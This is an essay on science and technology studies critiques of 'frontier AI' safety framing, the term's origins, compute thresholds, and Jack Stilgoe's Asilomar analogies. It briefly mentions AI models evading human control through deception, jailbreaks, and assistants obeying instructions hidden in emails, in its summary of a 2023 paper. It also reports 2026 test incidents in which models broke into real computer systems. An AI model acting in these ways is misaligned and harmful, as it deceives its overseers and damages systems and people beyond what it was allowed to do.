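# Science and technology studies critiques of "frontier AI" safety and of how governments choose which AI risks to act on

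## What does science and technology studies ask about risk?

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make, argue over and govern science and technology. Its researchers are mostly sociologists, anthropologists, historians and political scientists, and much of their work on risk comes from older controversies over nuclear power, pesticides, mad cow disease and genetically modified crops. Since 2023 some of them, including Jack Stilgoe of University College London, have extended this work to artificial intelligence. They object that governments have built AI safety policy around "frontier AI", a label used in 2023 policy papers for the most capable general-purpose models, and around the catastrophes those models might cause.

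Critics usually combine three claims about the frontier framing: that it is narrow, that it causes governments to neglect other harms, and that it serves the companies that build the models. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. A narrow policy might leave every other programme untouched, and a policy that took resources from other programmes might still cost the companies a great deal.

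STS has most to say about narrowness, which it examines through the concept of framing. Framing means deciding what a problem is about, and therefore which questions, experts and remedies count as relevant. Before anyone can measure a danger, somebody has to decide which danger to measure, in which people, and over what period. These decisions are partly technical, but they also depend on who gets to make them and what those people care about. STS treats the choice of risks as social in this sense, which is compatible with accepting that radiation causes cancer.

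### Why societies guard against some dangers and not others

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, starts from the premise that no one can add up all the dangers they face, yet everyone has to act, so every society guards against some dangers and neglects the rest. According to a September 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, the book's example is a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the dangers to worry about and act on.

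Douglas and Wildavsky thought that modern Americans choose in much the same way, and that the choice helps to hold groups together. A voluntary campaign group can do little to stop its members from leaving, but a belief that the outside world is corrupt and getting worse gives them a reason to stay. Groups at the "border" of society therefore tend to focus on pollution and irreversible damage. The powerful institutions at the "centre" expect the future to resemble the past, and worry less.

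The reviewer admired the book but lost patience with it because some pollution is real. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that a person who drank milk after eating vegetables would harm the cows. This did not harm the cows, but industrial pollutants do make people ill. Explaining why a group fears something does not establish whether the danger exists. In the case of AI, the theory fits people who fear extinction and people who fear biased algorithms about equally well, but it can't be used to determine which of them is right.

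Douglas and Wildavsky also sorted risk problems in the book by how certain the knowledge is and how far people agree about what they want, a more modest idea that has lasted better. Calculation settles a problem only when the knowledge is certain and people fully agree.

### What official risk assessment leaves out

Scientists advising a government often do the selecting. Brian Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, looked back at the nuclear disputes of the 1970s, when official experts defined the risk of nuclear power as deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. By that definition, nuclear power was less risky than driving a car. But opponents were asking about waste that would outlast governments, uranium mining, plutonium and weapons, civil liberties, and how many more plants would follow. They also asked why the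 institutions in charge would not discuss these issues.

Experts attributed the opposition to ignorance, a habit Wynne calls the "deficit model". He accepts that the public is ignorant of a good deal of science but denies that this explains the opposition. He also reports that people do not typically demand zero risk when interviewers let them talk freely. They want officials to admit that surprises will come, and they want a plan for the surprises, someone answerable for it, and a debate about what the technology is for.

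Wynne's best-known case, described in the 1992 paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, draws on interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where rain in May 1986 had deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. Scientists first said there would be no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, which everyone understood would last three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had based their model on alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium in, but the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where plants take it up again and sheep keep eating it. When scientists planned an experiment that kept sheep inside fences, farmers warned that animals used to open fell would lose condition. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. The farmers also asked whether some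 of the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a fire in 1957 had spread fallout over much the same ground.

The case is good evidence that experts can go wrong by relying on an assumption that outsiders are well placed to challenge. But it covers only one community, and the farmers are a favourable example because they know their own hills. It gives little reason to think that the general public would rank dangers better than specialists do.

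Sheila Jasanoff (2003) generalised the complaint in *Technologies of Humility*. She argued that governments have refined predictive methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, that project more control than anyone has. She calls these methods "technologies of hubris". In her simplest example, toxicologists have steadily improved their methods while still assuming that people meet one chemical at a time. In ordinary life people meet many together, and better tests of single chemicals will not reveal the combined effects. She wanted "technologies of humility" to complement the predictive methods. These come down to asking, of any project that would change society, what it is for, whom it will hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know.

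Jasanoff remarks in the essay that predictive methods favour well-defined, short-term risks over vague, long-term ones, especially in cultures that are optimistic about technology. If this were the only influence on policy, governments would be expected to focus on biased hiring software and ignore rogue superintelligence. Later critics of frontier AI, who draw on the same tradition, say that the bias now favours long-term risks. They may be right, but they need to show this for AI in particular.

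Part of their explanation comes from another of Jasanoff's ideas, the "sociotechnical imaginary" (sociotechnical means treating a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works). In 2015 she defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". One example, from her earlier essay, is the 1945 report *Science – The Endless Frontier* by the engineer and presidential adviser Vannevar Bush. In Bush's vision the American government would pay for basic research, scientists would choose the problems, and prosperity would follow. Bush wrote little about how the research would turn into technology. For decades policymakers pictured research flowing into technology as if through a pipeline, and the country built institutions, including the National Science Foundation, around this assumption,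 which hardly anyone had checked.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, has given the field a useful vocabulary for describing what people don't know. In everyday speech, "risk" can mean any possible harm. Stirling uses the word only for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes and assign sound probabilities to them, and he distinguishes these situations from three other conditions.

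| Condition | Are the possible outcomes clear and agreed? | Are the probabilities sound? | The river town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | A century of steady records gives the odds of a flood |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | The climate shifts, and the old records no longer give the odds |
| Ambiguity | No | Yes | Residents dispute whether losing homes, farmland or wetland is the harm that matters |
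| Ignorance | No | No | Something happens that nobody had thought to put on the list |

Officials have reasons to treat everything as though it belonged in the top row. Stirling, in *Uncertainty*, describes strong political pressure to justify decisions, which cuts short any discussion of how little people know. This is "closing down", where an assessment ends in one apparently definitive answer. "Opening up" means showing decision-makers the range of options and uncertainties, including how the answer changes when the assumptions change. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that different assumptions can yield very different probabilities, so anyone with an interest in the result has an incentive to choose the assumptions that produce the number they want.

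There is no long record of catastrophes caused by AI, so a percentage chance of human extinction is a judgement. Stirling's scheme gives good reason to distrust anyone who presents it as a measurement, but no reason to treat the chance as zero, which would be another form of closing down.

### Catastrophic, existential and present

The labels used in the argument about AI risk describe different things. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of vital systems. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, fraud and loss of privacy. The first label refers to scale, the second to scale and permanence, and the third to timing, so a present harm can be large and a distant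 one fairly small. The same weakness in a system might also let a thief empty a bank account this year and let someone else shut down a power grid later.

Institutions also combine catastrophic risks with other concerns. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found that the programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, included bias, misuse and "societal resilience" as well as catastrophic risks, even though critics of the frontier approach often cite the institute as an example.

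The split is sharper among researchers, for reasons that go back to how their fields began. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared three branches of AI research and found that each had formed around a different danger: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for research on robots and vehicles that work with people. AI safety researchers also look mainly at the long-term results of building misaligned systems, while fairness researchers study models already in use with flawed data. This pattern fits Douglas and Wildavsky's argument, but the branches also attracted people with different skills, so some division of labour is to be expected.

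### Three stories about AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps in the wider argument, using one manifesto-like text for each. They examine what futures the writers imagine, whom the writers trust, what role the writers give to science and technology, and how much room the writers leave for human choice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organisation concerned with existential risk, represents the first camp. Its 2025 text *The Problem* warns that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch" on development. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists. In it, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulators as an obstacle. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the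 computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, represents critical scholars. The institute wants communities that technology has harmed to help design research, be paid for it, and be free to refuse a system altogether.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinists. Each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which narrows the range of policies that look reasonable. It is refreshing that they treat critical scholars like everyone else, but the charge seems overdone, because "this will happen unless we act" is a conditional warning, as most sensible warnings are. They also write that critical scholarship implies governance is futile, but in the next sentence they write that it favours regulation and has informed the European Union's AI Act.

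Three texts are a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their analysis is a snapshot. They also say they have not traced how such stories reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or some other route. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that framings of AI are narrow, but does not show that a framing caused any government to neglect anything.

STS scholars disagree with one another and do not form a fourth camp with a settled view. They are divided over public participation, which outsiders tend to see as the field's universal remedy. Stirling wants to open assessments up. Douglas (2001), writing after the mad cow and foot-and-mouth crises, thought that the more widely officials open a technical question to non-experts, the less likely they are ever to decide it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans went back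 to Wynne's sheep farmers and treated them as experts without certificates. On that reading, the case supports listening to people with relevant experience rather than consulting everybody, and their theory sometimes recommends less public involvement. Jasanoff herself warned that openness can inflame a controversy. Critics of AI policy also disagree among themselves. In *Challenging the cosmocracy of certainty*, Braun and Zanotti (2026) complain that even hostile writing about AI treats it as a single finished thing, when it is many technologies that particular people are still making.

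Not all critics of the frontier framing work in STS. Gebru is a computer scientist, and so are several of the researchers who compared the three branches of AI research. Oldenburg works at a centre for the philosophy of AI. In law, Claire Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell themselves about AI shape what they decide to regulate. These writers borrow concepts freely from STS, and sometimes conclusions too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), for instance, calls existential risk a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows urgent current problems. This description combines a claim about AI, that the threat is imaginary, with the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. Testing the distraction hypothesis requires evidence about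 where attention and money have gone.

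## Where did the term "frontier AI" come from, and what does it leave out?

The term "frontier AI" has a short history and a written definition, so it is easier to check whether the framing is narrow than whether it causes neglect.

In October 2023 the British government published the agenda for its AI Safety Summit, where it hoped to reach a global consensus on the risks of "frontier AI". Stilgoe replied online that the government had let industry set the agenda, and wrote as evidence that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source. The first proper definition he could find was in a paper from earlier that year, which had a few co-authors from OpenAI and many more from elsewhere. He understood that people had used the term before then.

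The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to search databases for the term. In *Frontier AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, she reported that the Oxford English Dictionary traces "frontier" as an adjective for cutting-edge technology back to 1955, in a sentence about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" itself began appearing in news reports around 2018, often from China. On 12 March that year, China Daily quoted the science minister, Wan Gang, on training experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine said China led in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The oldest academic article she found was a 2019 piece by Chinese researchers about medicine, and there, as in the earlier examples, "frontier" just meant advanced.

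Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the term. Nerlich says more research is needed, but a single use from 2018 that has nothing to do with OpenAI is enough to show this. Stilgoe could more safely have said that AI companies helped to define the term. The paper Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind was Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out on 6 July 2023 and appeared on OpenAI's website at the same time. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Of the 24 people listed, eight gave an AI company as an affiliation, including four who gave OpenAI.

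On 10 July Markus Anderljung and two co-authors published a blog post with a slightly reworded definition. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had set up that spring with £100 million, as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It explained the new name in almost exactly the words of the July blog post. In about two months, a group in which one person in three had a company affiliation had supplied a government with its vocabulary. This shows that the group had real influence, but not what the companies gained from it.

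### What the 2023 definition covers

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are examples. Their examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personally tailored disinformation with little instruction, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They are concerned about serious physical injury or the disruption of important social functions on a global scale.

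The word "could" matters most here, because in July 2023 the group did not think any model in use had such capabilities. But nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify. A critic can fairly call this regulating a possibility. The group answers that by the time anyone has proof it may be too late, and they give three reasons.

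One is that capabilities arrive unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear all at once, though the group acknowledges that this is disputed. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to make it better at solving problems.

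Safeguards also often fail once a model is in use. People "jailbreak" models with prompts that get round the developer's restrictions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, which an AI assistant then reads and follows. And a developer can't see the context in which people will use a skill such as copywriting, which is harmless in a company newsletter but harmful in propaganda.

The last is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it into an imitation of ChatGPT.

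Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for a few sensitive sectors, such as policing, will miss some of the worst dangers, and that regulators have to reach developers before release. This seems right about when to intervene, but the argument applies equally to lesser harms. Jailbreaks also help ordinary fraudsters, and one of the paper's examples of misuse is a doctored photograph used for harassment. Only the clause about severe risks limits the focus to catastrophes, and including it is a choice about what matters most.

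### Applying it to three systems

Suppose a welfare agency trains a model on old benefit claims and uses it to score new claimants for likely fraud. The model wrongly flags 20,000 families, who lose their income for months. The definition excludes this system because it does one job and is not a foundation model. The number of victims makes no difference, since Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow models even when they are very dangerous. They mention a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for poisons, which produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. They reason that people who build such a tool intend or at least foresee the harm, so more targeted law can deal with them. That reasoning fits a poisoner much better than a welfare agency that means to catch cheats and hurts honest people by mistake.

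The paper's definition also leaves out a companion chatbot that a small company has built on a foundation model two years behind the leaders. Some users, including children, come to depend on the chatbot, and the harm to each of them may be grave. But the model isn't especially capable, and the harm isn't a threat to public safety in the paper's sense. If the company rented a leading model instead, that model would count as frontier AI, but only because it might help someone make weapons or spread propaganda. A tester who followed the definition would therefore have little reason to check how the model talks to children who depend on it.

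The term "frontier AI" covers a leading general model from the start, even if the model has passed every test and never hurt anyone, because it could still have a dangerous ability that the testers missed.

Because the definition is based on what models can do, it also leaves out most of what surrounds them. Whether the welfare system harms people depends on the quality of the agency's records, whether caseworkers trust the score, and whether claimants can appeal. STS scholars treat all of this as part of the technology. In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) similarly complained that a report commissioned by the American government located the danger in the trained model rather than in the taking of creative work, the treatment of data workers, or the use of algorithms to avoid responsibility.

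Anderljung and colleagues' definition is narrow, but they write that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader set of policies, and that the risks of current systems need urgent attention. Officials who used the label also listed other problems. The UK government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, for example, has sections on concentrated market power and damage to the information environment.

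### The case against the word

Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term "frontier AI". She and others object to it because the frontier in American history was land that settlers took from the people already living there. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that the idea has long given people permission to break rules. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and got to keep their claims, and AI companies have similarly trained models on copyrighted work in the hope that the law won't catch up. Bender adds that settlers saw inhabited country as empty space. PoliticsHome's *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, an opinion piece published before the 2023 summit, also linked the metaphor to colonial expansion.

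People also expect to push a frontier forward, so the word can make further development sound inevitable, as if we only had to decide how to manage it. This criticism is a bit unfair to the 2023 paper, which discusses licences for developing frontier models and says that the right decision may sometimes be not to release one.

When policy focuses on the most advanced models, the people who know most about its subject work for the few companies that build those models. In *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who stands to benefit. They think these questions are more fundamental than the safety testing that took up much of the British summit.

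The frontier metaphor has a real colonial history, but the argument that it shapes policy is weak. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has defended civil liberties online under the same metaphor. Nerlich noticed that the 2023 definition used a word associated with opportunity to signal danger, and she compared it to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The European Union offers a rough comparison, because it regulates much the same models under the plainer name of "general-purpose AI". Its code of practice for these models still concentrates on much the same risks as frontier AI policy does, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

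The worry about the leading companies holds up better, because it would remain even if everyone stopped using the term. It also became harder to dismiss as the definition changed. In its summit documents, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts this wording. The definition no longer mentions danger, so a model now belongs to the frontier because it is ahead. It drops out of the category when competitors overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed. If it could help someone make a weapon when it was the best in the world, it still can when it ranks tenth and is free to download. People who work in AI governance have seen the problem too. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,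 recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced current models but warns against focusing on them alone.

The best defence of the category is practical, since a regulator needs a target. A single set of rules for the welfare scoring system and the leading general model would include demands that make no sense for one of them, such as testing a fraud score for its knowledge of nerve agents. The Center for Data Innovation argues that frontier laws should stick to mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, because other laws deal with discrimination and surveillance. It cites Colorado's statute on automated decisions, amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act and rules in California, which all apply to how people use a system. This division is sensible where the other laws exist and somebody enforces them, but it doesn't help a claimant in a state without any.

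### From a definition to a number

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation, since a company can't easily tell whether it is bound by a rule about models that "could" be dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out what a legal definition might use instead, including technical inputs, measures of capability and the context of deployment. Lawmakers mostly settled on one input, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which they said might be more than any model had used by then.

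A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months, or twelve days to reach the lower European figure.

| Measure | Name for the category | Threshold when adopted |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | 10^25 operations |
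| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), 2025 | Frontier model | 10^26 operations |

In Europe, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that a company can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The American order required companies to report to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which covered some of the narrow but dangerous systems that the 2023 definition leaves out.

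The figure of 10^26 operations is now a poor marker of the frontier. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many used considerably fewer, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter on the post pointed out that the strongest models may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

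Under California's definition, then, most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026 are not frontier models. The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties attached to each frontier model don't extend to its other models. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them, though "considerably fewer" is too vague to confirm this. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that better data and new algorithms could produce leading models without record amounts of computing power, and they wanted the definition refined over time.

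In 2024, Bender objected to computing thresholds, remarking that the bar always sits conveniently just beyond what companies have already built. She distrusted the measure because she saw no reason to think ever-larger models would lead to general intelligence. She was right to distrust it, but it failed because developers learned to build very capable models with less computing power. That is more worrying for anyone concerned about catastrophe because, as backslashN notes, many proposals for international agreements depend on inspectors watching the largest computing clusters, and dangerous models may soon not need those clusters.

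*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a possible replacement for computing power at almost the same time. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is a closer measure of capability than a count of operations, but it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies also rarely publish it, so a regulator that switched from computing power to loss would depend even more on them to learn which models belong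 in the category.

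## What does Jack Stilgoe argue, and do his historical parallels hold?

Stilgoe's main argument is largely historical. He thinks governments have seen before what happens when the people who build a technology also decide what is dangerous about it. The argument doesn't depend on his mistaken claim about who coined "frontier AI". About three months before making that claim, he had set out the argument in a Research Professional News article that began with a 1975 meeting of scientists about early genetic engineering (Stilgoe, 2023).

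He developed the case in two essays for the journal *Science*. *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI* (2023) is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s and later became a severe critic of computing. The better-known Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Stilgoe wanted a test of what a machine does for the public, and IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists his six questions. Who will benefit, and who will bear the costs? What will the technology mean for future generations? What will it do to economies, to international security and to people's sense of what it is to be human? Is it reversible, and what limits does it need? The title of the second essay, *Technological risks are not the end of the world* (2024), sums up its view of extinction.

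### The argument, step by step

1. The people who develop AI have led the debate about its safety.
2. Their warnings deserve a hearing, but a warning doesn't tell a government what to do.
3. To decide what to do, a government has to settle who should benefit, who should pay and what limits to set. Technical knowledge can't settle these questions alone.
4. People who will use AI, or whose work it will disrupt, therefore need a hearing too.
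5. Meanwhile, talk of extinction has given politicians and the press something to discuss in place of the harms that AI systems already cause.
6. When developers set the agenda for earlier technologies, they left out much of what the public cared about, or wrote principles that had little effect.
7. Governments should therefore find out what people care about, and give them a real say.

Steps 1 and 6 are about who sets the agenda, and we can test them against the historical record. Step 5 is about speculation. The remaining steps are about democracy, and they would hold even if extinction were likely, because people whose lives are at risk have a good claim to be consulted. By democratising a technology, Stilgoe means letting people make decisions about it, though he remarks that people in Silicon Valley usually use the phrase to mean making it cheap and easy to use.

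Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. In the July article, Stilgoe calls science-fiction scenarios a "useful displacement activity". This is the distraction hypothesis, and he hints that somebody gains from the distraction but doesn't say who. He offers little evidence beyond the fact that researchers had spent years trying to interest policymakers in present harms. In October he went further, in a post quoted by Making Science Public, calling the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and asking for a discussion of people's "actual hopes and fears".

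"Imaginary" could mean that a danger can't happen or that it hasn't happened yet. The second meaning covers every disaster that people have prevented. Only the first would justify ignoring the danger, and neither the article nor the post gives a reason to believe the danger is impossible. That claim also fits badly with what Stilgoe had written in July about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He granted that they did not have to speak out and that they had "rung important alarm bells". Perhaps he thought they were right that AI needed governing but wrong about why.

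Stilgoe's own test also leaves catastrophe on the agenda. Two of its six questions concern future generations and reversibility, and extinction is the worst possible outcome on both. Anyone who applied the test honestly would have to ask how likely extinction is, then weigh it alongside lost jobs and wrongful decisions.

Stilgoe discloses that he also has a stake in the agenda. He was helping to lead a new programme on responsible AI, with £31 million of public money over five years, and he hoped the summit would help the programme change the debate. He points out that this is a small sum compared with what companies spend, but a reader who trusts Altman's warnings less because of Altman's interests should also trust Stilgoe's argument at least slightly less.

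### Bletchley and after

The governments at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Stilgoe wrote on social media that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the declaration because it covered a much broader range of risks than he had expected. He deserves some credit for saying so two weeks after accusing the government of letting industry set the agenda.

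Other academics disagreed about the declaration's focus. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from existential risks inspired by science fiction. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the declaration still concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) when biased outputs were more urgent. Elena Simperl of King's College London disliked the continued emphasis on frontier models because older systems were already doing harm.

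The declaration's breadth answers only part of Stilgoe's complaint, because a government can list bias and privacy in a communiqué without involving anyone new in the discussion. The Oxford Scientist reported that few civil society groups received invitations to the summit, while technology executives played a prominent part. A separate "AI Fringe", where Stilgoe spoke, covered subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate, but its discussions did not seem to reach the people at the summit.

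Stilgoe made the democratic argument again in 2024, in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*. He welcomed an experiment in which Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its Claude model, but objected that AI companies consult people about design and not about regulation.

His position had changed little by March 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published that month with Stilgoe as one of its five authors, reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. It concludes, as he had before, that policymakers and researchers should stop speculating about potential future risks and work on the sociotechnical risks that already concern the public. The word "speculative" has replaced "mostly imaginary" and is easier to defend.

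The method is in slight tension with Stilgoe's earlier argument that experts shouldn't decide which risks matter, since he and his colleagues now offer experts' worries as a "corrective" to the focus on extinction. They would reply that they were looking for a range of opinion, not predictions. Their respondents answered in the summer of 2024, when the models were far weaker. The paper came out before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models under test broke into real computer systems, so it can't show whether those incidents changed his mind.

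### Asilomar, 1975

Stilgoe's main precedent began in 1972, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew what the hybrid might do if it escaped. In 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop work on such "recombinant DNA" until they understood the hazards, and the scientists complied. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

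In February 1975 about 140 people spent four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, working out how to resume recombinant DNA research. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, physicians, journalists and officials. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that fear of the dangers prompted the meeting, but the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

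They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and prescribed precautions for each. The precautions included physical barriers in the laboratory and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that paid for much of the research, made the recommendations a condition of its grants.

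The organisers had decided in advance to discuss little besides laboratory safety. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". Public interest groups took no part, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Senator Ted Kennedy called the scientists' efforts commendable but inadequate. Stilgoe quotes his objection that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Reporters had attended, so the meeting wasn't secret, but Kennedy's point was that nobody had given the biologists authority to decide.

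The historian Susan Wright made the most detailed case against the meeting in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that leading scientists reduced a broad political question to the problem of laboratory accidents because they could solve that problem themselves. Military use and the social effects of altering living things dropped out of the discussion. Between 1978 and the early 1980s, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages until most experiments needed no special approval. Wright attributed much of this to pressure from researchers and a young biotechnology industry, and thought officials had drawn broad conclusions from limited evidence about one weakened laboratory strain.

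Berg saw the same events as a success. Blue and Hogan report that he thought the meeting worked because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. In 2008 he wrote that scientists had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA, and none was known to have harmed public health. On this account, the scientists also deserve credit for relaxing the rules, because they started with strict ones when they knew little and loosened them as they learned more.

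Decades of further work have given no sign that the relaxation was a mistake, though a clean safety record can't show whether the precautions were good or the danger was small to begin with. Wright may well be right that commercial pressure sped up the relaxation. The meeting handled the question it addressed well, but the critics have a better point about the questions it left out. One of these resurfaced in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos.

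In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) makes the broader charge that although Asilomar won scientists their autonomy in the short run, self-regulation eventually produced "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, a science policy scholar at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that the meeting's framing has kept scientists from understanding what worries the public (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*). This is hard to reconcile with the response to genetically modified crops, which American farmers and shoppers accepted with far less fuss than Europeans did, even though Asilomar shaped American policy most directly.

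The recombinant DNA history supports Stilgoe on who sets the agenda, but counts against him on speculation. In both that case and AI, developers had a large part in defining the danger, and defined it as something developers know how to handle. But recombinant DNA had not made anyone ill in 1974, so the moratorium was a response to an imagined harm. The scientists then kept to immediate, practical hazards and left out the remote and disturbing ones, and their critics have complained about it ever since. In 2023 critics accused AI developers of the reverse, focusing on remote hazards and neglecting immediate ones. Developers did the choosing in both cases, but the history gives no general reason to prefer near risks to distant ones.

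The parallel does not hold when it comes to money. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because academic biologists needed its grants, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own funds. Commercial interests existed in the 1970s too, and Blue and Hogan note that two of the pioneers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, later received the patent that launched the biotechnology industry. But that industry mostly developed after the rules were made, while AI companies were already selling their product to millions of people when governments began to discuss rules.

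Containment doesn't carry over well to AI either. A biologist in 1975 could plan to keep a microbe inside a sealed room, but an AI company makes its model available to the public on purpose. Biology has also moved towards deliberate release. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology spoke to NPR about engineered bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). Such a use conflicts with scientists' assumptions about containment fifty years ago.

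### Asilomar again, 2017 and 2025

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre, along with some economists, lawyers and philosophers. They produced 23 voluntary principles. Stilgoe thought the meeting was more inclusive than the one in 1975, but he called the principles "weak and speculative" and said they had done little to shape the technology.

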